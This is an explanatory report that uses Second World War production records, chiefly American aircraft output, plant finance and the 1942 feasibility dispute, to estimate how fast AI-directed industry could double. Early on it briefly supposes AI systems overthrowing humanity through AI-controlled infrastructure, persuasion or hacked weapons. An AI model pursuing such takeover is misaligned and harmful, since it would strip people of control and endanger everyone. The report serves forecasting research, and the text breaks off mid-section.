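# Using wartime industrial mobilization to estimate how fast AI could scale up physical production

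## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Industrial mobilization redirects an economy's plants, workers and materials to one urgent purpose, usually war. The largest examples date from the Second World War. American factories delivered about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, and the Soviet Union multiplied its tank output while German armies occupied much of its industrial west. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence now use these episodes as evidence about how quickly AI systems could multiply factories, robots and weapons if they came to do the work of engineers and managers better than people do.

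### Why the wait for factories matters

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contrasts how quickly software can be copied with how slowly machines are built. Once a developer has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel. If engineers perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would still need years to build millions of them. An AI with vast computing power but few machines would therefore have to wait for more machines or rely on human workers in the meantime.

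The length of that wait could affect who ends up with power. Forethought argues that a fast physical expansion could give the country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. It could also make AI systems capable of overthrowing humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. But an AI that took power through persuasion, or by hacking existing weapons, would not need to build factories first, so wartime growth rates don't help estimate that danger.

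Suppose two rivals have industries of equal size and expand them at the same rate, but one starts L months earlier. If output doubles every T months, the early starter's output stays 2^(L/T) times its rival's. A one-year head start multiplies its relative output by 16 if the doubling time is three months, by 2 if it is one year, and by only about 1.26 if it is three years. The same lead in AI could therefore lead to an overwhelming advantage in production or a modest one, depending almost entirely on the doubling time.

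If a rival starts with eight times as much industry, the leader in AI has to double its own industry three more times than the rival does just to match it in physical production. Catching up can happen quickly. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, Germany built 8,295 military aircraft in 1939 and the United States built 2,141. In 1941 the United States built 19,433 and Germany built 11,776. It helped the United States that German output grew by only about 40 percent in those two years. The leader in AI would never catch up with a larger rival that grew just as fast.

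### Why writers on AI look to wartime economies

A forecast about AI needs evidence from times of sudden and almost unlimited demand for a complicated physical product, from buyers who hardly care about the price. These conditions rarely occur in peacetime, but they have occurred several times in war, and officials kept detailed records. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, collects cases in which an outside shock forced manufacturers to raise output fast, and uses them to judge how far robot production might accelerate. It concludes that very fast growth is physically achievable, but cautions that the historical cases do not identify which component or kind of factory would limit robot production. It also assumes throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. The wartime record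 therefore provides a rate for industry under human direction, and any allowance for more capable direction by AI has to be added and justified separately.

The argument needs six terms.

- A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can guide a forecast. Denain and Rivière's includes American fighter planes, American and Soviet tanks, synthetic rubber, and the drones and artillery shells of the war in Ukraine.
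- *Mobilization*, as defined above, covers the whole redirection. After the attack on Pearl Harbor the US government cut civilian production so hard that small firms had little choice but to take war work.
- *Conversion* is the switch of an existing plant from one product to another. Ford turned its Louisville plant from petrol cars to electric ones in eight to ten months.
- *Diversion* is the growth of one kind of output at the expense of another, so that total output grows by less. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, who oversaw air matters at the War Department, protested that the Navy was still putting aluminium into soda fountains and lockers when the aircraft programme would need more than 80 percent of the supply.
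- *Slack* means workers and plant that stand idle and can go to work without leaving another job undone, such as an unemployed machinist whom an aircraft company hires.
- *Lead time* is the delay between the decision to expand and the first output from the new capacity. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and the decision to build it came earlier still.

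Diversion and slack are easy to overlook because a table of aircraft deliveries doesn't show whether the workers came from other jobs or had been idle. Both matter a great deal when applying the growth rate to another economy, because an economy with no idle workers can still divert workers from other jobs but has no slack to draw on.

### From two output figures to a doubling time

The annual multiplier, m, is the factor by which output grows in one year. Given output in a first year and in a final year, n years apart, the average multiplier is:

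m = (final output / first output)^(1/n)

A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled each year, and a multiplier of 1 means that it stood still. The doubling time follows from m. After t months, output has grown by a factor of m^(t/12). Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms (written ln) gives:

doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln m

American aircraft output, for example, rose about 64-fold by weight between 1939 and 1944. Since 64 is 2^6, output doubled six times in 60 months, or about once every 10 months. The formula gives the same result, with m equal to 64^(1/5), or about 2.3, and 12 ln 2 / ln 2.3 equal to about 10. A common mistake is to count calendar years instead of the intervals between them. The period from 1939 to 1944 includes six calendar years but only five intervals, so n is 5.

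Small differences in m compound. A multiplier of 2.3 gives a 64-fold rise over five years, while a multiplier of 2.0 gives a 32-fold rise. When growth is slow, the doubling time is very sensitive to m. It is about 37 months when m is 1.25 and about 87 months when m is 1.1. Misjudging a slow industry's growth by a few percentage points can shift the estimate of when it will double by years.

Both formulas use only the endpoints and treat the growth rate as constant between them. In real expansions the rate varies. The weight of American aircraft output grew about 3.7-fold in 1941 but only 1.45-fold in 1944, compared with an average of 2.3-fold a year. The average may be good enough for forecasting output after five years, but it is a poor guide to the first year.

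### The choice of measure

The 64-fold figure depends on measuring aircraft output by weight rather than by number. Levenson (1944) defended this choice in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In a simple count, a trainer and a four-engined bomber are equal. Until 1943 the factories mostly built light aircraft, many of them trainers and fighters, but after that heavy bombers and cargo planes made up a growing share of deliveries.

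Aircraft production grew at very different rates depending on whether it is measured by number or by weight. Levenson's monthly table shows that the United States accepted 1,012 aircraft in January 1941 and 8,902 in May 1944, about a ninefold rise. The weight of those deliveries, including spare parts, rose thirtyfold, from 3.4 million to 102.4 million pounds. Over those 40 months, the monthly number of aircraft doubled roughly every 13 months and their weight roughly every 8. In Germany, the number grew faster than the weight. As its war turned defensive, German industry concentrated on small fighters, and the average airframe shrank from some 7,000 pounds in 1941 to little more than 4,000 in 1944. Between 1943 and 1944, the number of German aircraft grew by just under 60 percent and their weight by only 23 percent. Comparing the two countries by number of aircraft therefore overstates Germany's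 growth relative to that of the United States.

Counts can also mislead because people work to improve them at the expense of what isn't counted. American manufacturers wanted a good record of delivering complete aircraft, and some kept close to schedule by neglecting spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps had to use about a fifth of its new planes for parts, so the count of aircraft, though accurate, overstated how many it could fly.

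Money is the natural measure when products differ too much to compare by weight, but it mixes changes in quantity with changes in price. The value of American aircraft output rose about 30-fold between 1940 and 1944, less than the weight did, in part because aircraft became cheaper to make. Dividing value by weight gives about $22 per pound of airframe in 1940 and about $15 in 1944. The average cost of a B-17 bomber fell from $301,000 in the 1939–41 contracts to $188,000 in 1945. General inflation has the opposite effect, making output appear to grow faster than it did, so a careful comparison removes it first.

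The remaining candidate, share of the economy, measures something different, which is how much of a country's effort has gone into one purpose. It also can't exceed 100 percent. An industry with 0.3 percent of an economy can double its share only a little more than eight times before reaching that limit, and one with 6 percent only about four times. Growth in share must slow long before then, so a forecaster who extends an early trend will reach an impossible number within a few years.

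None of these measures suits every purpose, and the problem will be worse for robots than it was for aircraft. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced roughly 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and about 16,000 humanoids. A count of all robots would therefore mostly measure output of vacuum cleaners and drones. Measuring by weight would not help much, since a heavier robot is not necessarily more useful. It is probably best to count one type at a time and track changes in what a typical unit can do.

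### The choice of starting year

A smaller starting figure gives a larger growth multiple, and sources offer several starting figures for American aircraft production in 1939. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1953* (1953) gives 5,856 aircraft for that year, of which only 2,195 were military, slightly more than the 2,141 in the official history. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* starts from 921 "warplanes". Measured against the 96,318 aircraft built in 1944, these figures imply very different growth rates. The table lists them alongside the other series; the multipliers and doubling times are calculated with the formulas above.

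| What the series counts | First year | First output | Output in 1944 | Multiple | m | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft, civil and military | 1939 | 5,856 | 96,318 | 16 | 1.75 | 15 months |
| Military aircraft | 1939 | 2,141 | 96,318 | 45 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| "Warplanes" in 1939, all military types in 1944 | 1939 | 921 | 96,318 | 105 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Military aircraft | 1940 | 6,028 | 96,318 | 16 | 2.0 | 12 months |
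| Value of aircraft output | 1940 | $552 million | $16,745 million | 30 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Airframe weight | 1940 | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 45 | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Aircraft weight | 1939 | about 17 million lb (implied) | 1,101 million lb | 64 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Heavy bombers | 1940 | 61 | 16,045 | 263 | 4.0 | 6 months |

The 105-fold figure is the least reliable because its start and end points may not count the same types of aircraft. The 1944 total includes trainers, transports and liaison planes, which a strict count of warplanes would leave out. If the 921 were combat aircraft only, they should be compared with the 74,135 combat aircraft of 1944, which gives an 80-fold rise. Such mismatches are common in industrial statistics. The Aircraft Industries Association handbook warned that compilers used terms such as "the aircraft industry" with different meanings, so tables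 apparently on the same subject could differ by billions of dollars.

Heavy bombers show most clearly how a tiny starting base inflates growth rates. The armed services took delivery of only 61 in 1940, so the first few hundred from a new assembly line multiplied output several times. Annual deliveries doubled every six months on average from 1940 to 1944. The doubling time to 1944 lengthens to about nine months if the starting year is 1942, when output had reached 2,576, and to nearly sixteen months if it is 1943. A product that did not exist in the first year has an infinite growth multiple, which is useless for a forecast.

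An earlier starting year can give a larger total increase but a lower annual growth rate. By weight, the increase is 64-fold from 1939 and 45-fold from 1940, but the annual multiplier is higher from 1940 because growth between 1939 and 1940 was comparatively slow. The annual rate matters more for a forecast, and choosing a starting year requires a judgement about that slow first year. It could be treated as part of the expansion, which a new expansion may well have to go through too, or as a year of near-peace with no counterpart in the new case. Reasonable people can disagree about this, so it is sensible to calculate the rate from at least two starting years and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

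The same caution applies to current robot production figures. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from what they call a "tiny, anomalous base", because customers have bought most humanoids for research or marketing and few for productive work. They consider the growth rate for four-legged robots more reliable. Production of those has been doubling every ten months and reached about 81,000 in 2025.

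### One product, one sector, the whole economy

Much of the confusion about wartime growth comes from applying a rate from one level of the economy to another. Heavy bombers are one product of the aircraft industry, which is one part of American manufacturing, and the wider economy also includes farms, railways, shops and hospitals. Narrower categories can grow faster because they can draw resources from the rest of the economy.

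Aircraft plant and equipment grew far faster than those of US manufacturing as a whole. According to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*, aircraft plant in the United States was worth $114 million in 1939 and about $3.9 billion at the end of 1944, a 34-fold increase. Plant in all of manufacturing grew 1.6-fold, from $39.6 billion to $63.6 billion. These figures are construction and equipment costs with no deduction for wear, so they measure investment rather than output, but the difference in growth is too large for that to explain. Because the aircraft industry began so small, its 34-fold expansion by itself enlarged the country's manufacturing plant by just under 10 percent.

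Output shows the same pattern. American manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, which gives an annual multiplier of about 1.25 and a doubling time of 38 months. This overstates the underlying trend, because 1938 was a recession year. The economy as a whole grew even more slowly. A claim that American industry doubled every ten months during the war mistakenly applies the aircraft figure to all of industry.

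A short formula connects the levels. Let s be a sector's share of the economy at the start, k the multiple by which the sector grows, and d the fraction of its extra output that came out of other sectors through diversion. At constant prices, and with nothing else changing, the whole economy grows by a factor of:

1 + s (k − 1)(1 − d)

Suppose a hypothetical sector makes up 0.5 percent of the economy and grows 64-fold. If all of the extra output is new, because slack or higher productivity supplied it, the economy grows by about 32 percent. If two-thirds of it replaced other production, the economy grows by about 10 percent, even though the sector's own production record is the same.

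Which level matters depends on what one fears or hopes an AI might do. How soon it could have ten million humanoid robots is a question about one product, and much of the increase in output could come from diversion. Denain and Rivière estimate that if humanoid makers took every suitable gearbox, the world's present output of precision gearboxes would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times the number built in 2025. Humanoid production could then grow thirtyfold without any growth in the gearbox industry, though the makers of other machines that use those gearboxes would go without. Whether the country that controls the AI could out-produce all its rivals together is a question about very large sectors, perhaps the whole economy. Diversion helps far less there, because there is little left outside to divert from.

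## American arms production from 1939 to 1945

Aircraft accounted for about a quarter of the $183 billion that the United States spent on munitions during the war. The armed services counted them every month, by type and by factory, so the build-up is unusually well documented. The yearly totals below come from *The Production Record*. Each m is the ratio of a year's output to the previous year's, and those for 1945 use eight months' output scaled up to a full year. The weights include spare parts, and the 1939 weight is implied by the 64-fold rise described earlier.

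| Year | Military aircraft | m | Airframe weight (million lb) | m | Heavy bombers | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | about 17 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 24.6 | 1.4 | 61 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 313 | 5.1 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 | 2,576 | 8.2 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 | 9,485 | 3.7 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 | 16,045 | 1.7 |
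| 1945 (Jan–Aug) | 46,001 | 0.7 | 580.3 | 0.8 | – | – |

Some of the growth percentages in the official history don't match its own totals. For example, it lists a 134 percent rise in weight for 1943, but the totals show a 141 percent rise. The multipliers here are based on the totals.

Aircraft production grew at its fastest rate in 1941, by both number and weight, though the country was at peace until the last weeks of the year. Heavy bomber production grew fastest in 1942, from a base of only 313. The largest absolute increases in aircraft production also came after 1941. American factories delivered about 13,000 more aircraft in 1941 than in 1940, 28,000 more in 1942 than in 1941, and 38,000 more in 1943 than in 1942. Ilzetzki (2023) writes in *Learning by Necessity*, a study of productivity in the wartime aircraft plants, that aircraft procurement took off only after Pearl Harbor, which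 is right for quantities. But forecasters apply growth rates to a new industry, and the growth rate for aircraft was highest in 1941.

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest, gives monthly production figures, and its yearly totals are within about 1 percent of those above. The number of aircraft produced each month levelled off in the autumn of 1943, rising only from 8,271 in October to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944. Their total weight grew by another third between October and its peak in May 1944, as production continued to shift to heavier aircraft.

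The decline after that is not evidence of a physical ceiling. The services cut their aircraft programmes during 1944, and employment in the plants that the Army Air Forces supervised fell by more than 20 percent. According to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the country could have made more munitions that year, but the services did not need them. Anyone who fits an S-shaped curve to the American series and treats its top as the limit of industrial capacity will probably set the limit too low.

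### Orders and plant finance

The expansion began with foreign orders. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft to help catch up with the German air force. Most were trainers or outdated models. In April and May 1940 they ordered roughly 6,000 combat aircraft. Britain took over the French contracts when France fell, and by the end of September 1940 it planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft in all.

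The two governments also paid for factory space and machinery. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines, mostly before the United States began its own large programme in June 1940. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* puts their contribution to plant and faster production at $123 million by February 1941, about 3 percent of what the country invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Yet it estimates that the foreign money brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. That estimate is a historian's judgement, not a calculation, but it's plausible. The floor space of airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later, before any of the big government-financed bomber plants had opened.

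President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft on 16 May 1940. *Production Planning and Organization*, from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, notes that this was about as many as the country had built since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. Manufacturers were reluctant to build the factories because the emergency might end and leave them with plants that nobody needed. They calculated that under existing tax law it would take them sixteen to twenty years to write off the cost of a new factory. In October 1940, after a dispute that had held up contracts all summer, Congress let them do it in five.

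Many companies and banks still would not take the risk, so the government took most of it. A manufacturer could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, if it wanted to own its plant. It could also borrow under a contract in which the government promised to pay the plant's full cost within five years and then normally took ownership. Most often the government built the factory itself, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the lending agency, and leased it to a private company. The company supplied the managers and workers and did not have to worry about what the building would be worth after the war. By 1945 the government had provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

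Machinery and equipment accounted for about 61 percent of the money spent on factories under Army Air Forces supervision, and buildings for 35 percent. An aircraft factory needed jigs and fixtures to hold parts in position, dies to shape them, and machine tools to cut them. Much of this equipment suited only one aircraft model. In August 1940 the War Department let manufacturers buy it before they had signed production contracts, so that work could start at once.

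The official history gives average times for each route to higher output:

- A new aircraft assembly plant took 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months to the first acceptable aircraft.
- Expanding a plant already in production took about 21 months.
- Changing a working plant from one type of aircraft to another took 28 months, though the plant usually went on building the old type for much of that time.
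- A new engine plant took 23 months.

Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant. Conversion had to wait for special machinery, which took about as long to make as a new building took to construct, so having an existing building saved little time. Across all kinds of facilities, conversion was usually faster than new construction, but the advantage was much smaller than one might expect from not having to build a factory.

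### What the car industry converted

Car makers produced $142 million worth of munitions in 1940, compared with about $3 billion worth of cars and trucks. Their munitions output rose to $933 million in 1941, but more than half was military vehicles and parts, which required little conversion. Their civilian business was booming, and they did not want to give it up.

The government restricted civilian production in stages. In May 1941 the Office of Production Management, the federal agency then responsible for war production, ordered a 20 percent cut in car output for the model year starting in August. The limit depended on output in the previous twelve months, so the companies stockpiled steel and built cars faster than ever until it took effect. In August they agreed to cut output by 43.4 percent over the year. The government stopped production altogether only after Pearl Harbor, banning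 the manufacture of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942.

Until then the cuts were mainly meant to save materials, since the car industry had used 18 percent of the country's steel and half its rubber in 1939. Officials were afraid to close car plants before there were enough defence orders to keep their workers employed. A plant that closed too soon would have added nothing to arms output for months, and its skilled workers might have gone elsewhere.

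Both the car companies and their critics underestimated how much of the car industry's equipment could be converted to munitions production. The companies, which had an interest in a low estimate while they were still selling cars, said that they could convert only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools. Labour leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent. By June 1942 the companies had converted 66 percent.

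Much of the car industry's contribution to aircraft production nevertheless came from factories that had never made a car. No company would convert its plants unless its competitors did the same, because it would lose its place in the market. Car factories also lacked the space and overhead clearance to assemble large aircraft. So the government provided new plants. Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine factories, and Ford built one next to its River Rouge works. Dodge's engine plant in Chicago cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. Packard was a partial exception, because it built engines in a disused plant it owned in Detroit.

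A forecast needs to distinguish converted plants from new ones. A converted plant stops making its old product, so some of its new output replaces existing production. A new plant adds capacity, though it still competes for machine tools, materials and workers. The official history suggests that aircraft production gained mainly managers and engineers from the car makers, and machinery and buildings to a lesser extent. Counting car plants alone would give a poor estimate of how much the industry could help, or how soon.

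### Licences, subcontractors and new workers

Aircraft companies also spread work among firms that had never built a complete aircraft or engine. Of the two leading engine makers, Pratt & Whitney licensed other companies to build its engines, while Wright preferred to open its own branch plants, though it also licensed two car makers. Between July 1940 and August 1945, Wright and its licensees delivered 219,000 engines. *The Production Record* credits Pratt & Whitney and its licensees with 394,000, but that includes Packard, which built the British Merlin engine under contract. Without Packard the figure is 339,000, over 50% more than Wright's. Wright had led in total horsepower until 1941, so licensing probably helped Pratt & Whitney expand faster, though the two companies also differed in products and customers.

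Airframe makers used subcontractors, which produced about 30 percent of airframe weight during the war. (An airframe is an aircraft without its engines, propellers and equipment.) Airframe makers also shared designs, so Boeing, Douglas and the Lockheed subsidiary Vega all built Boeing's B-17 bomber. Sharing put several companies' plants and managers to work on one design, but each company had to learn to build it.

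The industry also had to train new workers. Its employment, including subcontractors, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went. The new assembly lines divided the job into tasks that an inexperienced person could learn quickly. Even so, many workers left, and in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. They therefore had to do more than twice as much training as the growth in employment would suggest.

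Some aircraft were not ready for combat when they were delivered. To keep the assembly lines moving, the Army Air Forces accepted standard models and sent many of them to separate modification centres for new guns, armour, radios or fuel tanks. This work could take from a dozen to many hundreds of hours per aircraft, and the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Production figures count aircraft when the services accepted them, so they date their military usefulness slightly too early.

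### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

The best-known of the new factories was Ford's at Willow Run, near Detroit. It grew out of a plan made in late 1940 to increase production of the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Ford was to make 100 sets of parts a month, which Consolidated and Douglas would assemble at new plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa. The government paid for the Willow Run plant, and in 1941 it raised the plant's planned output to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month.

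Ford tried to set up a full assembly line from the start. The drawings it received covered only about 80 percent of the bomber and were inconsistent in places, so its engineers redrew the whole aircraft, turning some 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Ford also struggled to adapt its car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected. It started production later than most other airframe manufacturers.

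*Aircraft and Equipment* lists the B-24s accepted from each plant. These figures are for complete aircraft, so some bombers credited to Fort Worth and Tulsa contain parts made at Willow Run.

| Plant | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 (Jan–Aug) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego (existing plant, enlarged) | 7 | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
| Ford, Willow Run (new) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |
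| Consolidated, Fort Worth (new) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | 0 | 2,743 |
| Douglas, Tulsa (new) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 394 | 562 | 0 | 964 |
| North American, Dallas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 905 | 0 | 966 |

Two years after the original plan, Willow Run had delivered 24 bombers. It averaged 108 a month in 1943 and 333 a month in 1944. In 1944 it produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than any other American plant and more than half of Germany's total.

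The older plant in San Diego built 96 percent of all B-24s accepted in 1942 and was still well ahead of Willow Run in 1943. Willow Run's cumulative total did not pass San Diego's until 1945, so Ford's approach was worthwhile only because the war lasted long enough. For output within two years, enlarging an existing plant would have been better, if one had room to grow.

*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a page from The Henry Ford museum, describes the factory as building one B-24 every 63 minutes. The figure makes sense only for working hours or for a short peak, because a plant working at that rate day and night would build more than 8,300 bombers a year, and Willow Run's best year was 3,991. It also doesn't measure how long each bomber took to build, since an assembly line can finish one every hour while each spends weeks moving along it.

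### How long the build-up took

The lead time depends heavily on the starting date. The table shows the months from three possible starting dates until monthly output first reached half its eventual peak, and until the peak itself. It uses April 1938 as the date of the first foreign orders.

| Counting from | Half of peak number (Nov 1942) | Half of peak weight (Apr 1943) | Peak number (Mar 1944) | Peak weight (May 1944) |
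|---|---|---|---|---|
| First British and French orders, spring 1938 | 55 | 60 | 71 | 73 |
| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft, May 1940 | 30 | 35 | 46 | 48 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 11 | 16 | 27 | 29 |

The United States reached half its peak aircraft output less than a year after Pearl Harbor, but most of the preparation came before the attack. By December 1941 the government had committed more than a billion dollars to new plants, and companies had finished enlarging many of their old ones. None of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized after June 1940 had delivered an aircraft by then, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war depended mainly on the enlarged older plants. A country that had only the industry of 1938 and began mobilizing on the day of Pearl Harbor could not have matched American production in 1942.

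The spring of 1938 is probably too early a starting point, because the first orders were small and the expansion was not urgent. May 1940 seems the fairest choice for a country that suddenly decides to arm. Counting from then, output took about two and a half years to reach half its peak by number and almost three by weight. This estimate still assumes that someone else has already paid for part of the expansion.

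Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the lead time look shorter but also makes growth look slower. Monthly deliveries rose almost tenfold between January 1940 and December 1941, doubling every seven months by both number and weight. After that, the number doubled only every 14 months and the weight every 10 months until each peaked. A forecaster who combined the earlier period's growth rate with the later period's lead time would therefore predict a faster build-up than the one that occurred.

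The First World War gives some idea of what happens when a country mobilizes its industry late. American industrial mobilization began in earnest only with the declaration of war in April 1917. According to *Industrial Mobilization*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), most American equipment and munitions production did not begin to meet wartime needs until a few months before the armistice of November 1918, and tank production never did. Artillery typically took 12 to 18 months from the first order to production in quantity. American soldiers depended largely on British and French weapons. The late start was not the only reason for these shortages, because the country also had less experience and fewer modern designs than in 1941.

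Cancian and colleagues write that the United States was mobilizing as fast as it could by the time of Pearl Harbor. That seems overstated, since Detroit's automakers were still making cars and had converted only a fraction of their capacity. It is harder to dispute their observation that American forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944, even though mobilization had begun before Pearl Harbor.

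Design added a further delay. *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, from The Army Air Forces in World War II, puts the usual lag between an aircraft's conception and its use in combat at three to five years or more, and reports that the Army Air Forces fought the whole war with aircraft that were in production or development before Pearl Harbor. According to dates in *The Production Record*, six combat aircraft begun before 1939 took an average of four and a quarter years from the start of design to delivery of the 500th aircraft. That average excludes the B-17, which peacetime budgets had delayed. Five begun later took about three years on average. The P-51 fighter took only two, but the B-29 bomber took four despite its high priority. An estimate of how fast a new machine could reach mass production therefore depends on whether a design already exists. If it doesn't, some of the design work can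 overlap with construction of the factory, but the factory cannot deliver its first machine until both are ready.

### Roosevelt's targets

On 6 January 1942 Roosevelt announced goals of 60,000 aircraft for that year and 125,000 for 1943. Factories delivered 47,836 and 85,898, or 80 and 69 percent of the targets. The first twelve-month period in which they produced 60,000 ended in May 1943, five months after the deadline. They never produced 125,000 in twelve months; the most they produced was 101,409, from September 1943 to August 1944. Even in the peak month, they produced aircraft at a rate of fewer than 110,000 a year.

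The shortfall disappears when output is measured by weight. The airframe weight produced would have been enough for 66,000 aircraft in 1942 and 156,000 in 1943, both above the targets, if aircraft had stayed at their 1941 average of about 4,200 pounds without spares. But this comparison makes the programme look more successful than it was, because the government had already decided to build many more heavy bombers when Roosevelt set his goals. The fairest assessment is probably that the factories missed very ambitious targets, but that a count of aircraft overstates the shortfall.

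Earlier plans had also been too optimistic. In July 1940 American and British officials set a tentative objective of 12,899 military aircraft for American use and export by the following April, but industry produced 6,933. William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who directed production planning in 1940, made a much more accurate longer-range estimate. In the weeks after Roosevelt's first call, he warned that 50,000 aircraft would take two and a half years. Deliveries from June 1940 onward passed 50,000 in August 1942, about three months sooner than he predicted, though more than two-fifths of the aircraft were trainers.

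## What delayed the American effort

The causes of delay in American arms production determine how much faster it could have grown under better direction. Some of the delay came from poor decisions, as when officials ordered too much, ordered too late, or sent materials to factories that couldn't use them yet. The rest came from physical processes, such as making a machine tool or building a chemical plant, which take a minimum time whoever is in charge. If an AI system planned better than people do, and people followed its plans, it could remove most of the delay caused by decisions. It would shorten the physical delays only if it found a faster way of doing the work.

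Many delays combined late decisions with the time needed for construction. If a plant takes two years to build and the government orders it a year late, only the extra year is a decision delay. That year delays the whole project only if the plant is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the project's shortest possible duration. Delivering steel to a shipyard a month sooner, for example, doesn't finish ships any earlier if the yard is waiting for turbines.

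### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In the first half of 1942 the Army, the Navy and the other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, according to *Defensive War*, part of a government history of the wartime administration. That was more than the American economy had produced in any earlier year. About $68 billion was for munitions and $12.6 billion for industrial expansion. Manufacturers signed contracts even when their plants were full, because the prices were generous and they hoped to expand.

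Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry, and that month it added up the services' programmes for the year. They came to about $60 billion, but the Board estimated that the economy could deliver at most $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that industry beat this maximum by 10 percent, which implies about $44 billion. The services had therefore planned for about $16 billion more than industry delivered.

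The economists Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who led the committee's research, argued for cutting the programmes. In March 1942 Kuznets tested the programmes against four limits: national income, raw materials, industrial facilities and labour. A programme had to fit within all four, since spare labour could not make up for missing copper. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, summarizes his findings. He expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942, and he judged that the programmes needed more workers than the country had. He also thought the munitions programme for 1943 was impossible.

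Nathan presented the argument to the Board on 6 October. By then the programmes for 1943 stood at $115 billion, which he said the economy could not produce. Actual output supports his claim. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces the Board's later figure of about $80 billion for munitions, war construction and new war plant in 1943. The two totals may not cover exactly the same items, but that probably does not explain a gap of about $35 billion.

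General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, wanted the analysis "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He thought the data were unreliable and the differences between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing the goals. Ambitious goals were also defensible, since they might push manufacturers to do more than they thought possible.

Impossible orders left some contracts unfilled and also disrupted other production. Each contractor began hiring workers and ordering metal, parts and machinery, and its suppliers then tried to expand too. Factories ended up with some of what they needed and waited for the rest. Output of easy items ran ahead of schedule while hard items fell behind, so the services could not assemble complete, usable equipment. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels.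 During the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials ran out.

The economists largely won. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise their programme, and Roosevelt backed him. On 12 November the Army cut its supply programme for 1942 to $31 billion, from $62 billion on 1 February. The new figure was roughly what industry produced that year. So late in the year, the cut mostly brought the programme into line with what had already happened, and the change to the plans for 1943 was more useful. The economists also concluded that the Allies could not invade Europe before 1944. It is harder to say how much that influenced the generals, who by November had sent American troops to North Africa instead. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute as the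 prelude to a key decision on how many people the country would put in uniform.

About eight months passed between Kuznets's first report and the November cuts. Ignorance explains only part of this decision delay, because the Board had a broadly correct analysis in March. But it had left procurement to the services, and each service's supply officers defended their own programme. The authority to act on Kuznets's forecast would have helped more than a better forecast.

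### How the priority system broke down

Factories had more orders than they could fill. Since the summer of 1940, the government had used priority ratings to decide which orders came first. A manufacturer had to fill a higher-rated order before a lower-rated one, so an order for tank parts went ahead of an order for toasters. The original ratings were A, B and C, each with ten numbered grades.

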